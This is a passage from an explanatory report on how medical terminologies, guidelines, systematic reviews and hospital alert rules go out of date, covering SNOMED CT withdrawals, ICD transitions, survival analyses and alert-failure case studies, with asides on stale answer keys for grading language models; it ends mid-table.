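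Withdrawals for being outdated were much rarer. The change tables in *Would SNOMED CT benefit from realism-based ontology evolution?* list 1,201 such withdrawals over the five years to January 2007. That is about 240 a year, or fewer than one in a thousand of the roughly 309,000 concepts then active.

The "outdated" label is a poor measure of staleness, though. According to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT April 2026 International Edition* (2026), the editors withdrew 12 procedures with "physiatric" in their names as outdated that month and linked them to concepts for nonsurgical manipulation. The word had fallen out of favour, but the treatments had not necessarily changed. Changes in medicine itself often lead to additions or edits, which the withdrawal counts leave out. For example, SNOMED International's *2026 Early Visibility Release Notifications* (2026) included a plan to revise the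 concepts for neuroendocrine tumours to match the World Health Organization's latest tumour classification.

Some withdrawals reflect a decision about what the terminology is for. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) records the withdrawal of eleven concepts of the form "Awaiting" followed by a procedure. The editors decided that waiting for a procedure is an administrative situation outside the scope of the international edition, and they gave no replacement link. Patients were still waiting for operations, so the change fits Ceusters and Smith's third reason for change, a reassessment of what is relevant.

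The editors withdrew "Herbal medicine" in April because its definition varies by country. A single international code would cover products that count as herbal medicines in one country but not in another. The problem probably existed from the start, and finding it required no new knowledge about herbs.

### Judging an old version by a newer one

In *Applying Evolutionary Terminology Auditing to SNOMED CT* (2010), Werner Ceusters applied his and Smith's idea of judging an old version by a newer one, using the latest version as the benchmark for all the others. Suppose the latest version has dropped 4 of an old version's entries as wrong and added 10 new ones, including 4 for drugs that did not exist when the old version came out. The auditor would count 4 mistakes and 6 omissions in the old version, excluding the 4 new drugs because nobody could have listed them at the time.

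The method assumes that editors change entries because the world has changed or because they understand it better. When Ceusters applied the method to 18 versions of SNOMED CT, he found that the concepts had improved minimally and that better understanding accounted for far fewer changes than expected.

In January 2003 the terminology's editors withdrew the entry for the free-base capsule of the HIV drug saquinavir as a duplicate of the mesylate salt capsule, although they are different forms of the drug. They reinstated it in January 2004, withdrew it that July, reinstated it in January 2005, and withdrew it again that July. The US drug regulator had approved one form in 1995 and the other in 1997, so changes in the market or the science don't explain the reversals.

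An auditor using the January 2003 version as the benchmark would have concluded that the 2002 version contained a duplicate. A year later, an auditor doing the same check would have found no error in the 2002 version and an omission in the 2003 one. The result depends on whether the latest edits to the benchmark were correct. Anyone who estimates how stale an answer key was by comparing it with a revised key also assumes that the revisions are correct, and should check at least some of them against other evidence.

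Ceusters and Mullin partly overcome this weakness by using old versions to find mistakes in the newest one. For example, the editors withdrew "Septicemia" as a duplicate, which was probably right. But bacterial sepsis had belonged to the category "Infection of bloodstream" through its link to septicemia, so it lost that category when septicemia was withdrawn. Ceusters and Mullin inspected 100 of the concepts that fit this pattern and judged that 91 still lacked at least one category they should have had. They judged the same of 83 out of 100 concepts with a second pattern, in which a concept had lost a category and later regained it. These are the judgements of two researchers, but they suggest that reviewers can use the history to find errors that the current version alone would not reveal. They also show that a correct edit in one place can cause an error somewhere else, as it could in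 XCON.

### What a withdrawal does to a value set

Doctors can often record the same condition or treatment with several codes. Anyone who wants to find all the relevant patients needs a value set, a list of codes that together stand for one idea. If the terminology's editors withdraw a code on the list, whoever maintains the list has to decide what to do about it.

SNOMED International's *Maintenance and Management* describes the usual procedure. The maintainer compares the new release with the previous one to find the withdrawn codes, looks up the reason for each withdrawal, and follows the historical association to any replacement. Software can do all three steps, but whether it can also substitute a new code for the withdrawn one depends mainly on how many replacements there are.

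| Reason for withdrawal | Possible links | Number of replacements | Can software make the swap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Same as | One | Yes |
| Mistaken | Replaced by | One | Usually |
| Ambiguous | Possibly equivalent to | One or more | Not safely, because the intended meaning is uncertain |
| Outdated | Replaced by, possibly replaced by, or none | None, one or several | Usually, if there is only one |
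| Against editorial policy | Replaced by, alternative, or none | None, one or several | Usually, if there is only one close match |
| Meaning unknown | None | None | No |

A value set for patients on the mesylate form of saquinavir might include two codes that the editors withdrew in January 2007. One was for a mesylate capsule, and its "replaced by" link led to a single new concept for the same product. A program could replace the old code with the new one, and the list would still serve its purpose.

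The other code was for "Saquinavir 200mg capsule", which did not specify the form. The editors withdrew it as ambiguous and linked it to both the mesylate and the free-base capsules. The program could add both to a list meant to find everyone on saquinavir, but adding both to a list of mesylate patients would bring in people on the free-base form. Even a maintainer who makes the right choice for future records can't tell from the old code which capsule an earlier patient took, and would need other evidence, such as a pharmacy record.

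The maintainer has even less guidance for the "awaiting" concepts, because the release includes no codes to replace them. A hospital that used one to find patients waiting for a procedure might create a local code or take the information from its scheduling system, but a program can't make that decision by following links.

Single replacements can also cause trouble, because the new concept is sometimes broader than the old one. In one of SNOMED International's examples, "Disorder of posterior pituitary" replaces "Other disorder of the neurohypophysis, NEC". Both names refer to the back part of the pituitary gland, but NEC means "not elsewhere classified", so the old concept covered only disorders without a category of their own. A list that automatically included everything under the new concept, which covers all disorders of the posterior pituitary, could pick up many more patients.

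Someone therefore has to check the substitutions, and there can be many. *A Validation Tool (VaPCE) for Postcoordinated SNOMED CT Expressions* tested 868 coded descriptions of cancer types that researchers had written using the January 2021 release. By 2024, 161 of them, nearly a fifth, contained a withdrawn concept. This is much higher than the withdrawal rate across SNOMED CT, partly because some withdrawn concepts appeared in several descriptions. The researchers found an equivalent for all 79 withdrawn concepts, and an expert checked each one.

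A replacement code may later be withdrawn too. DICOM (2024), the standard for medical images, had replaced an old code for "Spine" with a newer one. SNOMED CT then withdrew the newer code as ambiguous, so DICOM had to replace it as well.

Some value sets are defined by a rule, such as "everything under infectious disease", rather than a fixed list. A rule picks up new concepts automatically, but it can lose old ones. The *SNOMED CT Inactives Fact sheet* explains that a withdrawn concept no longer has parents or children, so it falls outside every category. A search using the rule would miss patients whose records still contain the old code, without producing an error message. Hospital alerts have also failed after code changes.

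Removing a withdrawn code everywhere would also be a mistake. Doctors shouldn't be able to select it for new records, but a researcher studying patients from ten years ago may need it. Researchers can instead translate old data into current codes before analysing it. SNOMED International's *Historical Analytics* warns that this works only where editors have filled in the historical associations properly, and that analysts should leave the original records unchanged.

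Copying value sets multiplies the work of maintaining them. In *Value sets and the problem of redundancy in value set repositories*, Gold, Lehmann and colleagues surveyed people who use value sets in research, and 30 of the 36 who gave usable answers reused sets that others had made. Shared collections accumulate many versions of what looks like the same set. After a code is withdrawn, a maintainer may correct one copy while other people keep using the uncorrected ones.

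### When users stay on an old edition

Even a prompt correction has no effect until users adopt it. SNOMED International had released its November version by the end of October 2026, according to the US National Library of Medicine (NLM, 2026). But the current American edition, released in September, uses international content from July (NLM, *US Edition*, 2026). Just before the next edition, due in March 2027, a hospital with the latest American edition will be using international content that is about eight months old.

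The lag can be much longer when one reference depends on another. SNOMED International publishes a map from its concepts to the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization (WHO) maintains for health statistics. For the July 2026 map, the editors added 84 concepts, updated 58 and retired 54. The map covers that month's SNOMED CT, but it links concepts to codes in the 2016 version of ICD-10, the tenth revision. According to Dx Revision Watch's *World Health Assembly adopts ICD-11*, WHO had planned a 2019 version as its last update to ICD-10. The next revision, ICD-11, took effect in January 2022.

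A map's maintainers may have a good reason to target an old edition. The Australian Digital Health Agency's *ICD-10 Mapping Technical Guide* (2020) explains that the map is for organisations whose reporting systems use the 2016 edition. A map to a newer edition would give them codes that their systems might not accept. Still, a reference's recent release date doesn't guarantee that everything in it is recent.

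The United States took far longer than that to change editions. It adopted ICD-9-CM, its version of the ninth revision, in 1979. The World Health Assembly endorsed ICD-10 in May 1990, and American officials began using it for causes of death in 1999. Doctors and hospitals didn't switch to it for diagnoses until October 2015, according to *ICD-10-CM Major Milestones* (2019) by NCVHS, the committee that advises the US government on health data. For the sixteen years in between, the country classified deaths under ICD-10 and patients' illnesses under ICD-9-CM.

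In 1990 NCVHS was already concerned that additions to the classification might soon compromise its quality. A committee updated ICD-9-CM every year, but the classification's structure limited how many new codes would fit. *Transitioning to ICD-10* (2015), published by CMS, the agency that runs the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid, reports that many categories were full by then and that the United States was the last major industrialised nation to switch to ICD-10.

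The switch was difficult largely because so much depended on the old codes. Insurers used them to pay claims, and CMS and many private insurers couldn't process both old and new codes for treatment on the same date, so everyone had to change on the same day. Software vendors and health systems told NCVHS in 2002 that they could manage with two to three years' notice. The government first proposed October 2011, then moved the date to 2013 and again to 2014, before Congress ruled out any switch until October 2015. By then delay was expensive too, because many hospitals and insurers had already paid for new systems.

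A lag like this could also cause false alarms for someone overseeing a model. If a hospital checked a language model's diagnosis codes against an older edition, a correct code that exists only in the newer one would be marked wrong. This would continue until the hospital updated its own copy, even if the official reference was current. The hospital might have to keep using the old edition if its insurers still required it.

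The same pattern is repeating with ICD-11. NCVHS's *ICD-11 Overview* (2023) explains that the American version of ICD-10 was developed from WHO's 1990s text, and that US officials maintain it independently now that WHO has retired ICD-10. In 2024 NCVHS was still asking the government to put a single office in charge of coordinating ICD-11 for diagnoses. RACmonitor's *ICD-11 in 2025* (2025) described the US as still exploring whether and how to adopt ICD-11, more than three years after it took effect internationally.

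## How fast written medical knowledge goes out of date

A terminology's release history shows how often its entries are edited, but not how fast they go out of date. Measuring that requires comparing old entries, including unedited ones, with current knowledge. Medical researchers have done this for clinical guidelines, which advise doctors on treating a condition, and for systematic reviews, which collect the studies on a question and often pool their results.

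### Edits to hospital rules

Many hospitals run rules that check patients' records and warn doctors of problems. In one collection of 36 such rules, 19 (53%) changed within nine months. About the same share of XCON's rules changed in a whole year.

*Evolution of a knowledge base for a clinical decision support system* (Jenders, Huang and colleagues, 1998) examines which parts of such rules people edit. It covers 156 rules that Columbia-Presbyterian Medical Center developed over 78 months and used in practice. The hospital wrote them in the Arden Syntax, a standard language that divides each medical rule into labelled sections. The 156 rules had 2,020 versions, or about 13 each, with 5,528 changed statements.

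As an invented example, a rule might warn a doctor when a patient taking a certain heart drug has low potassium. The table shows what each section of that rule could contain and what share of the changes at Columbia-Presbyterian was made to that section.

| Part of the rule | In the potassium example | Share of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | The test for whether the level is too low | 38.7% |
| Action | The warning and who receives it | 17.8% |
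| Queries | The request to the database for the latest potassium result | 15.0% |
| Other data definitions | The names the rule uses for the results it retrieves | 12.4% |
| Everything else | Title, author, explanation and so on | 16.1% |

If the laboratory renames its potassium test, someone has to edit the query, even though the medical knowledge hasn't changed. An edit to the logic might reflect new evidence about which levels are dangerous, or it might just stop the program from repeating the same warning every hour. The counts don't show which kind of edit was more common.

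Systematic reviews allow a more direct comparison of how often a text is edited with how often its conclusions go out of date. In *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Identifying Out-of-Date Systematic Reviews*, Pattanittum, Laopaiboon and colleagues (2012) examined 80 reviews on pregnancy and childbirth from Cochrane, an international organisation that produces such reviews. The reviewers had updated 48 of the 80 at least once, but reported a changed conclusion in only 8.

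A lack of edits doesn't mean that a reference is current. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, found that 64.3% of 8,477 Cochrane reviews had never been updated. Some were too new to need an update, and others covered questions on which no important study had appeared. The rest were out of date, but publication dates alone aren't enough to tell how many.

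### How survival analysis works

Researchers usually use survival analysis to estimate how fast written medical knowledge goes out of date. Medical researchers also use this method to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. It requires choosing a starting date and an event that marks an entry as out of date. For a guideline, the starting date might be the day it was published or the day its authors last searched the literature, and the event might be the publication of a study that contradicts it.

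Many entries are still valid when a study ends, so their full lifespans are unknown. The Kaplan–Meier method counts each of them for as long as the researchers observed it. Suppose a team follows ten recommendations and one goes stale in the first year, which leaves 90% valid. Three others then drop out of the study while still valid, because nobody searched for later evidence on them. Of the six that remain, one goes stale in the second year. The chance of surviving that year is therefore 5 in 6, and multiplying this by 90% gives an estimated 75% chance of staying valid for both years.

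Counting the three dropouts as valid throughout would have given 80%, and excluding them 71%. The Kaplan–Meier figure is a fair compromise if the dropouts would have gone stale at the same rate as the others.

A survival curve plots these percentages against time. It starts at 100% and steps down whenever an entry goes stale. The median lifespan is the time at which the curve reaches 50%.

### Guidelines and reviews with a median life of about five years

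Shekelle, Ortiz and colleagues (2001), in *Validity of the agency for healthcare research and quality clinical practice guidelines*, assessed 17 guidelines from this US government agency. They surveyed the 170 members of the panels that wrote the guidelines, 71% of whom replied, and searched the literature up to March 2000. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, and three were still valid. The team couldn't reach a conclusion on the last. According to a survival analysis, 90% of the guidelines were still valid after 3.6 years, but only half were after 5.8 years.

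The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes guidelines for the health service in England and Wales. *Median life span of a cohort...* (Alderson, Alderson and Tan, 2014) estimated that 86% of these guidelines were up to date three years after publication and that their median lifespan was 60 months.

Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, followed 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures, published between 1995 and 2005. They looked for signs that later evidence had made each review out of date. These included a pooled result that gained or lost statistical significance when the researchers added new trials, a change of at least half in the estimated size of an effect, new information about harm, and caveats that would affect a doctor's decisions.

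The median review stayed current for 5.5 years, but new evidence had made 23% out of date within two years of publication and 7% by the day they came out. Among reviews of the same age that were still current, those of cardiovascular treatments went out of date at about 2.7 times the rate of the others, although the sample was small and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 5.3.

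The same reviews appear to last longer when their age is counted from the last literature search instead of from publication. Only 11% showed a sign of being out of date within two years of the search, compared with 23% within two years of publication. A typical review was already more than a year past its last search by the time readers could find it in an index. Comparing two decay rates therefore requires knowing the starting point of each.

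### From whole guidelines to single recommendations

A guideline can contain dozens of recommendations, and one outdated item doesn't make the rest wrong. Researchers in Spain therefore followed individual recommendations, which are closer to the single entries of an answer key. They randomly sampled 113 recommendations from four national guidelines, on depression, prostate cancer, stroke and childhood obesity. They then searched for trials and reviews from roughly the next four years and found more than 39,000 references.

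Two clinicians and a specialist in guideline methods judged whether each relevant study could trigger an update. A recommendation counted as out of date from the day the first study they judged could trigger an update appeared, and time was measured from the original literature search. The share of recommendations still valid was 92.0% after one year, 85.7% after two, 81.3% after three and 77.8% after four.

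Those percentages apply to single recommendations, but a check on a model may draw on many at once. If ten recommendations each have a 92% chance of being valid and go stale independently, the chance that all ten are valid is 0.92^10, or 43%. The four Spanish guidelines had 249 recommendations in total, about 62 each. By the same calculation, fewer than 1 in 100 guidelines of that length would be entirely current after a year.

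That result is hard to reconcile with NICE's 86% after three years, unless people who judge a whole guideline accept some outdated details in it. The assumption of independence is also too strong. A single large trial of a drug can make every recommendation that mentions the drug outdated, so recommendations tend to fail in groups. If ten recommendations always went out of date together, the chance that all were valid would remain 92%. The real figure for most sets of ten is probably between 43% and 92%. Grouped failures happen less often than separate ones but do more damage, because a check that depends on the affected recommendations will go wrong on many questions at once.

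### How much is stale between reviews

Survival figures can also show how much of a reference is stale on an average day. Suppose recommendations go stale at a constant rate of λ (lambda) per year. The share still valid after t years is then e^(−λt), and the Spanish figure for three years gives the rate:

e^(−3λ) = 0.813, so λ = −ln(0.813) / 3 ≈ 0.069

At this rate, about 6.7% of the recommendations that are valid at the start of a year go stale by the end of it.

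Now suppose the maintainers review everything every T years and correct whatever has gone stale. The stale share rises from zero just after one review to 1 − e^(−λT) just before the next. Averaging it over the whole cycle gives:

average stale share = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

For a three-year cycle, λT is 0.207 and e^(−0.207) is 0.813, so the average is 1 − 0.187/0.207, or about 9.7%. For a one-year cycle, the average is about 3.4%.

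This assumes that corrections reach users as soon as the maintainers finish searching for new evidence. If publication takes another d years, every entry is already d years old when it arrives, and the average becomes 1 − e^(−λd)(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT). The last column of the table shows the results for a one-year delay.

| Time between reviews | Stale just before a review | Average stale share | Average with a one-year publication delay |
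|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.7% | 3.4% | 9.8% |
| 3 years | 18.7% | 9.7% | 15.7% |
| 5 years | 29.2% | 15.4% | 21.1% |

If an organisation reviewed its guidelines every year but took a year to publish the results, its readers would get about as much stale advice as if it reviewed them every three years and published immediately. Publishing faster can therefore matter as much as reviewing more often.

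The formula also depends on the reviews taking place. Ghazal, Khabsa and colleagues (2026) found that only 12% of guideline organisations expired their guidelines at a fixed frequency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Cochrane published "living" reviews, which it publicly committed to updating as evidence arrived, but *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* found that 13 of the 25 had never been updated.

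### Why the rate doesn't stay constant

Recommendations in the Spanish sample went out of date more slowly as time passed. In the first year 8.0% went out of date, then 6.8% of the remainder in the second, 5.1% in the third and 4.3% in the fourth. A mixture of fast-moving and slow-moving subjects would produce this pattern. If 80 of 100 recommendations never changed and the other 20 were in a field where half of the valid ones went out of date each year, ten would go out of date in the first year, five in the second and two or three in the third. The rate for the whole group would fall even though each recommendation's risk stayed the same. However, only 25 recommendations in the Spanish sample went out of date, so the slowdown could also be chance.

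Whole guidelines showed the opposite pattern, going out of date faster as they aged. The figures from Shekelle and colleagues imply that guidelines went out of date at an average rate of about 0.03 a year for the first 3.6 years and 0.27 a year from then until 5.8 years. Among NICE's guidelines, 86% were still current after three years. At a constant rate, half would still have been current after almost fourteen years, but Alderson and colleagues found a median of five years.

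Guidelines may seem to go out of date more slowly at first because changes have to build up before people call a guideline outdated. NICE also checked its guidelines three years after publication, so it may have missed some that went out of date earlier. Whatever the cause, someone who measured only the first three years and assumed a constant rate would have overestimated the typical lifespan nearly threefold.

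A document's age is also an unreliable guide to whether it needs updating. Ahmadzai, Newberry and colleagues (2013), in *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews*, monitored 24 American reviews and gave each a low, medium or high priority for updating. The two high-priority reviews were 29 and 54 months past their last search, but some low-priority reviews were up to 33 months past theirs, and one medium-priority review was 62 months past. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council allows for such differences in *Updating* (2024), which advises giving each recommendation its own review date.

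### Faster change during the pandemic

More recent work has measured the lifespan of recommendations in living guidelines, which a standing team revises as needed when new evidence appears. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,182 of NICE's COVID-19 recommendations from March 2020 to August 2022, with NICE's staff searching for new evidence every week. The median recommendation lasted 739 days, or about two years.

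The 739 days are much shorter than the five years for NICE's ordinary guidelines, but the two figures measure different events. McFarlane and colleagues counted a recommendation as expired whenever NICE updated or withdrew it, even if staff had only fixed a link or clarified the wording. Such edits made up 163 of the 954 changes. The other 791 were classed as "major", but these included moves to another guideline and new evidence reviews that left the advice unchanged. The 739 days therefore reflect how often NICE edits its recommendations as well as how fast they go out of date.

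Comparisons within the study are more informative, because the same organisation applied the same procedures throughout. Advice on drugs had a median life of 335 days, compared with 775 for other treatments. Recommendations based on quantitative studies lasted 321 days, while those based on the committee's consensus lasted 739.

In cardiology, unlike in COVID-19 guidance, advice backed by data tends to outlast expert opinion. Shah and Hasty (2014), in *Durability of cardiology practice guidelines varies with level of evidence*, summarise research in which recommendations backed by several randomised trials lasted longest as guidelines were updated. The difference probably comes from the maturity of the two fields. COVID-19 research started from nothing, so more trials were likely to follow an early one within months and change the recommendation based on it, while nobody was running studies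 to test much of the committee's practical advice. A cardiology recommendation backed by several trials had already survived some attempts to overturn it.

### Who decides that something is outdated

Each of these rates depends on someone's judgement about whether new evidence matters enough to trigger an update. In the Spanish study, the clinicians and the methods specialist often disagreed about which studies did. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.1 to 0.2, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

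Suppose two people each read the same 100 studies and mark 10 as important enough to trigger an update. If they chose at random, they would have about one marked study in common. If they have two in common, they agree on 84 of the 100 studies, including 82 that neither marked. Kappa is only 0.11 because they agree on so few of the marked studies.

The Spanish team settled its disagreements in online meetings, so another panel might have produced a different survival curve. The result also depends heavily on how serious a change has to be to count. The clinical experts the researchers surveyed knew of relevant new studies for 56% of all 249 recommendations, but thought the evidence justified an update for only 27%. In the random sample of 113 recommendations, the panel found that 25 (22%) needed updating.

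New studies reversed the direction of just one of those 25 recommendations, on drugs for depression. Two-thirds of the studies that could trigger an update changed the quality of the evidence behind a recommendation. If only reversals counted as going stale, 1 in 113 recommendations would be stale after about four years. A grader who checks whether a model recommends the right treatment would be misled by that reversal, but perhaps not by a change in how certain the evidence is.

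#### Statistical tests also disagree

Even with a numerical test, whether a review counts as out of date depends on which test someone chooses. Pattanittum and colleagues applied five published methods to the same 80 reviews, comparing each review's current result with what it would have been without the latest three years of studies. One method flagged 34 reviews as out of date, two flagged 7 each, and two flagged none. Only one review was flagged by all three of the methods that flagged any.

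Two of the methods gave very different totals even though both looked for a change of at least 50% in a treatment's effect. Suppose a review finds that a treatment cuts the risk of a complication by 10%, to 0.90 times the usual risk, and new trials move the estimate to 0.96, a reduction of only 4%. The method that flagged 34 reviews compares the two reductions, a drop of 60%, and classes the review as outdated. The other method compares 0.96 with 0.90, a change of about 7%, and classes it as current.

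The more sensitive method uses the same numerical signals that Shojania and colleagues used, so a different test might have given their reviews a median life longer than 5.5 years. But the gap between methods may be smaller in other samples, because Pattanittum and colleagues included only reviews whose earlier results were not statistically significant. When an effect is small, a slight shift can look like a large proportional change.

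#### When trained reviewers do better

Better procedures can produce more reliable judgments about when a review needs updating. Shekelle, Motala and colleagues (2014), in *Assessment of a method to detect signals for updating systematic reviews*, tested their own system, which combines a limited literature search with a survey of experts. In 2009 they had predicted how urgently a set of AHRQ reviews needed updating. AHRQ then commissioned full updates of nine of them, including two they had rated low priority, so the test could reveal both overestimates and underestimates of urgency. Predicted and actual priorities agreed well, with a kappa of 0.74.

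The system was best at identifying conclusions that had not changed. Of the 85 conclusions the team had called still valid, 83 remained fully valid. Of the 42 it had flagged as at least possibly out of date, 22 clearly changed, and the other 20 changed only in part or not in substance. The study covered only nine reviews, and the same group made the predictions and judged the results, but it suggests that an overseer could trust a careful judgment that an entry is still valid more than a warning that it may be stale.

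One of the warnings turned out to be too strong. The team had recommended deleting a conclusion about endoscopic treatments for acid reflux because manufacturers had withdrawn procedures from the market. But one of the original procedures was still in use, new ones appeared, and one of the withdrawn procedures later came back, so doctors needed an updated conclusion.

#### Disputes that more data may not settle

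The same review can also be out of date for one user and current for another, because they use it for different purposes. Ahmadzai and colleagues describe an American project whose users decide which new drugs to pay for, so the project has a strong reason to update a review when a new drug appears. Someone writing a treatment guideline might not care about one more drug of a familiar type.

A recent dispute in vascular surgery is over how much weight to give one trial. The European Society for Vascular Surgery (ESVS) revised its advice on medical devices coated with the drug paclitaxel after a trial called SWEDEPAD 2 reported findings on deaths. *When should clinical practice guidelines change?* accepts that the findings deserve attention but argues that it is still debatable whether they are robust enough to justify a major change. It is therefore unclear whether the trial made the old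 advice out of date or the ESVS replaced advice that was still sound.

Some organisations judge whether advice is outdated by its age instead of by the evidence, which makes their figures hard to compare with survival studies. *Developing a strategy for identifying recommendations prioritized for implementation* classed 44% of 958 recommendations from Colombia's health ministry and the World Health Organization as outdated, and another 15% as close to outdated. The second category suggests that age played a part. The share of outdated recommendations also depends on how long publishers leave old advice in circulation, as well as on how fast it goes out of date.

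Advice can also stop being right before new evidence appears. *Quantifying the Age of Evidence* gives the example of aspirin for preventing a first heart attack or stroke. Aspirin seems to help less than it did in trials from the 1980s, perhaps partly because people in recent studies have healthier habits and better control of their risk factors. If so, the old advice weakened gradually as patients changed, but a survival analysis would date its end to the first new trial that showed the difference.

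### Why a medical rate doesn't transfer to other fields

Medical references go out of date at different rates. NICE's advice on COVID-19 drugs had a median life of less than a year, while Miller estimated that the known findings for a typical disease change by 1–3% a year. The rate of 0.069 is based on one panel's judgments of recommendations from four Spanish guidelines, and it mostly reflects how often researchers published trials and reviews on those topics.

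A company's product list goes out of date when the company launches a product, and a list of office-holders goes out of date after an election. Such changes can be frequent, or can come all at once after years of stability, and neither pattern fits a curve based on clinical trials. Answer keys for language models go out of date unevenly, because some questions are about facts that change every year and others are about facts that never change.

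How an entry goes out of date also depends on its size. A medical recommendation may specify the patients, the treatment and the strength of the evidence, so it can go partly out of date in several ways. An answer key may store only a name or a number, which is usually either right or wrong. Judges would probably agree more easily on these shorter entries, but they would still have to decide how to handle questions with disputed answers.

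The maintainers of an answer key could estimate how fast it goes out of date by taking a random sample of entries with known dates and having two people independently check each one against current sources. If the two checkers agree little better than the Spanish panel did, the maintainers would need to define "outdated" more clearly before the estimate was very useful.

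## How hospital alert rules fail after they fall behind

Survival studies of medical advice test whether the advice is still right, but a hospital alert can stop working even when it is, because the rule behind the alert also depends on drug codes, lists and other software that people change for unrelated reasons. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four alert failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where they could read the record system's source code and interview its developers.

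### How a new drug code silenced an alert

Amiodarone treats irregular heartbeats, but it often makes the thyroid gland underactive. The hospital therefore wanted patients on the drug to have a thyroid test every year. In simplified form, its alert rule was:

> IF the patient has been on drug 40 for at least a year and has had no thyroid test in the past year, THEN suggest a thyroid test.

The number 40 was the record system's internal code for amiodarone. In November 2009 the code changed to 7099, but nobody updated the rule.

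Patients who were already taking amiodarone kept code 40 in their records, so the alert still worked for them. New patients had code 7099, which the rule did not include. This made no difference for the first year, because the alert was not due until a patient had taken the drug for a year. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code replaced them.

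In February 2013 Adam Wright, one of the researchers, used this alert as an example while demonstrating the record system for a comparison of several vendors' products. It failed to appear for several test patients who had been on amiodarone for more than a year and had never had a thyroid test. The hospital corrected the rule the next day, and the number of alerts jumped.

The researchers estimated how many alerts were missing by fitting a trend to the daily counts from before and after the fault, allowing for quieter weekends. The trend predicted 33,293 alerts during the faulty period, but the system produced only 23,519. That is a shortfall of 9,774 alerts, or 29%, which is about eight a day over 39 months. The same alert can appear several times for one patient, so fewer than 9,774 patients were affected. The study did not establish how many of them missed a test or came to harm.

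By 2013, the rule's assumption that code 40 covered everyone on amiodarone was out of date. The medical advice was still as sound as it was in 2009, and a doctor reviewing that advice would have had no reason to question the code number.

### A failure that users noticed at once

Another alert at the hospital suggested an antiplatelet drug, such as aspirin, for patients with coronary artery disease who were not already taking one. These drugs help prevent blood clots. To make the rule easier to maintain, its developers used a separate classification service to identify antiplatelets instead of listing the drugs in the rule.

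After a server restart, a database fault caused the service to stop identifying any drug as an antiplatelet. Patients on aspirin looked untreated, so the alert appeared for them too. Over 19 days it fired 94,343 times instead of the expected 24,751, an excess of about 3,700 alerts a day. Users began to complain almost immediately, but the hospital's technical teams took weeks to find and fix the cause.

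In this case the service had broken, and nothing had gone stale. But as with amiodarone, the fault was in something the rule depended on, and the rule had not changed.

The other two failures had different causes:

| Alert | What went wrong | How long it lasted | Estimated effect | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid tests for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code changed | 39 months | 9,774 alerts missing | By chance, in a demonstration |
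| Lead tests for two-year-olds | Someone added two conditions, apparently by accident | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing | From a graph of alert counts |
| All reminders | A software upgrade introduced an error | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | Users complained |
| Antiplatelet drugs for heart patients | The drug classification service failed | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Users complained |

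The amiodarone case prompted the researchers to graph all 201 of the hospital's active alerts, which is how they found the lead-test failure. Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children, but the alert for two-year-olds had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. Someone had added conditions on the patient's sex and smoking status without specifying any values to match, so the rule could never apply. The hospital's change log didn't include this edit or the later one that removed the conditions. An automatic log was also faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to work out what had happened.

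### Why an outdated list can cause either noise or silence

*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) analysed 68 failures from 14 American healthcare sites. One involved carbamazepine, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. A medical centre's alert suggested a blood test for patients who had taken the drug for a year without having its level checked. The rule identified these patients using a value set that covered several brands, including the extended-release Tegretol-XR.

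When another extended-release brand, Equetro, came onto the market, the centre added it to the drug dictionary so that doctors could prescribe it, but nobody added it to the rule's value set. As a result, doctors received no reminders for patients taking it. An analyst discovered the problem while reviewing prescriptions for the drugs named in alert rules. Prescriptions for Tegretol-XR had dropped suddenly because doctors had switched to the new brand.

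Every code in the value set was still correct, so checking the entries one by one would not have revealed the gap. Such a check can find a withdrawn code but not a missing one. The drug-name check that Hakim and colleagues built for translated safety reports has the same weakness.

A code missing from an alert rule can also produce too many alerts. One hospital laboratory adopted a newer thyroid test and changed the code for its results from "TSH" to "TSH3". An existing alert was supposed to suggest thyroid testing only for patients without a recent result. Its rule did not include the new code, so the alert suggested tests that patients had just had.

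The difference arises because one rule used the carbamazepine list to identify patients who needed the alert, while the other used the thyroid result to identify patients who did not. Lists can also contain too much. In *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022) found this problem in nine cases involving the way patients take a drug.

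One of these was an alert for smokers who were not taking any medicine to help them quit. The organisation had defined its list of such medicines by ingredient, including varenicline, which US regulators had approved in tablet form for this purpose in 2006. In 2021 they approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. The spray joined the list automatically, so the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used it, even though they were not being treated for smoking. One of the researchers checked the list after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

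In another case, an alert prompted users to order blood monitoring for patients on cyclosporine. Transplant patients who take the drug by mouth need this monitoring, but those who use it as eye drops do not. Users who dismissed the alert left comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!"

| Problem with the list | List of patients who need the alert | List of patients who don't need it |
|---|---|---|
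| An entry is missing | Missed alarm (new brand of carbamazepine) | False alarm (thyroid result under a new code) |
| An entry doesn't belong | False alarm (cyclosporine eye drops) | Missed alarm (varenicline nasal spray) |

Automatic updating therefore doesn't solve the problem. Defining a list by ingredient would have picked up Equetro, which a fixed list of products would have missed, but the same method let in the nasal spray that a fixed list would have excluded. Wright and colleagues recommend that developers consider limiting a list to particular forms of a drug even if no other form exists yet, and that software flag new forms of existing drugs for someone to review.

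### How many of the failures were due to staleness

In 2018, Wright and colleagues analysed 68 alert failures and sorted them by cause. They gathered the failures from interviews, an online form, records of how often alerts fired, and the comments users left when they dismissed alerts.

| Cause | Number of failures |
|---|---|
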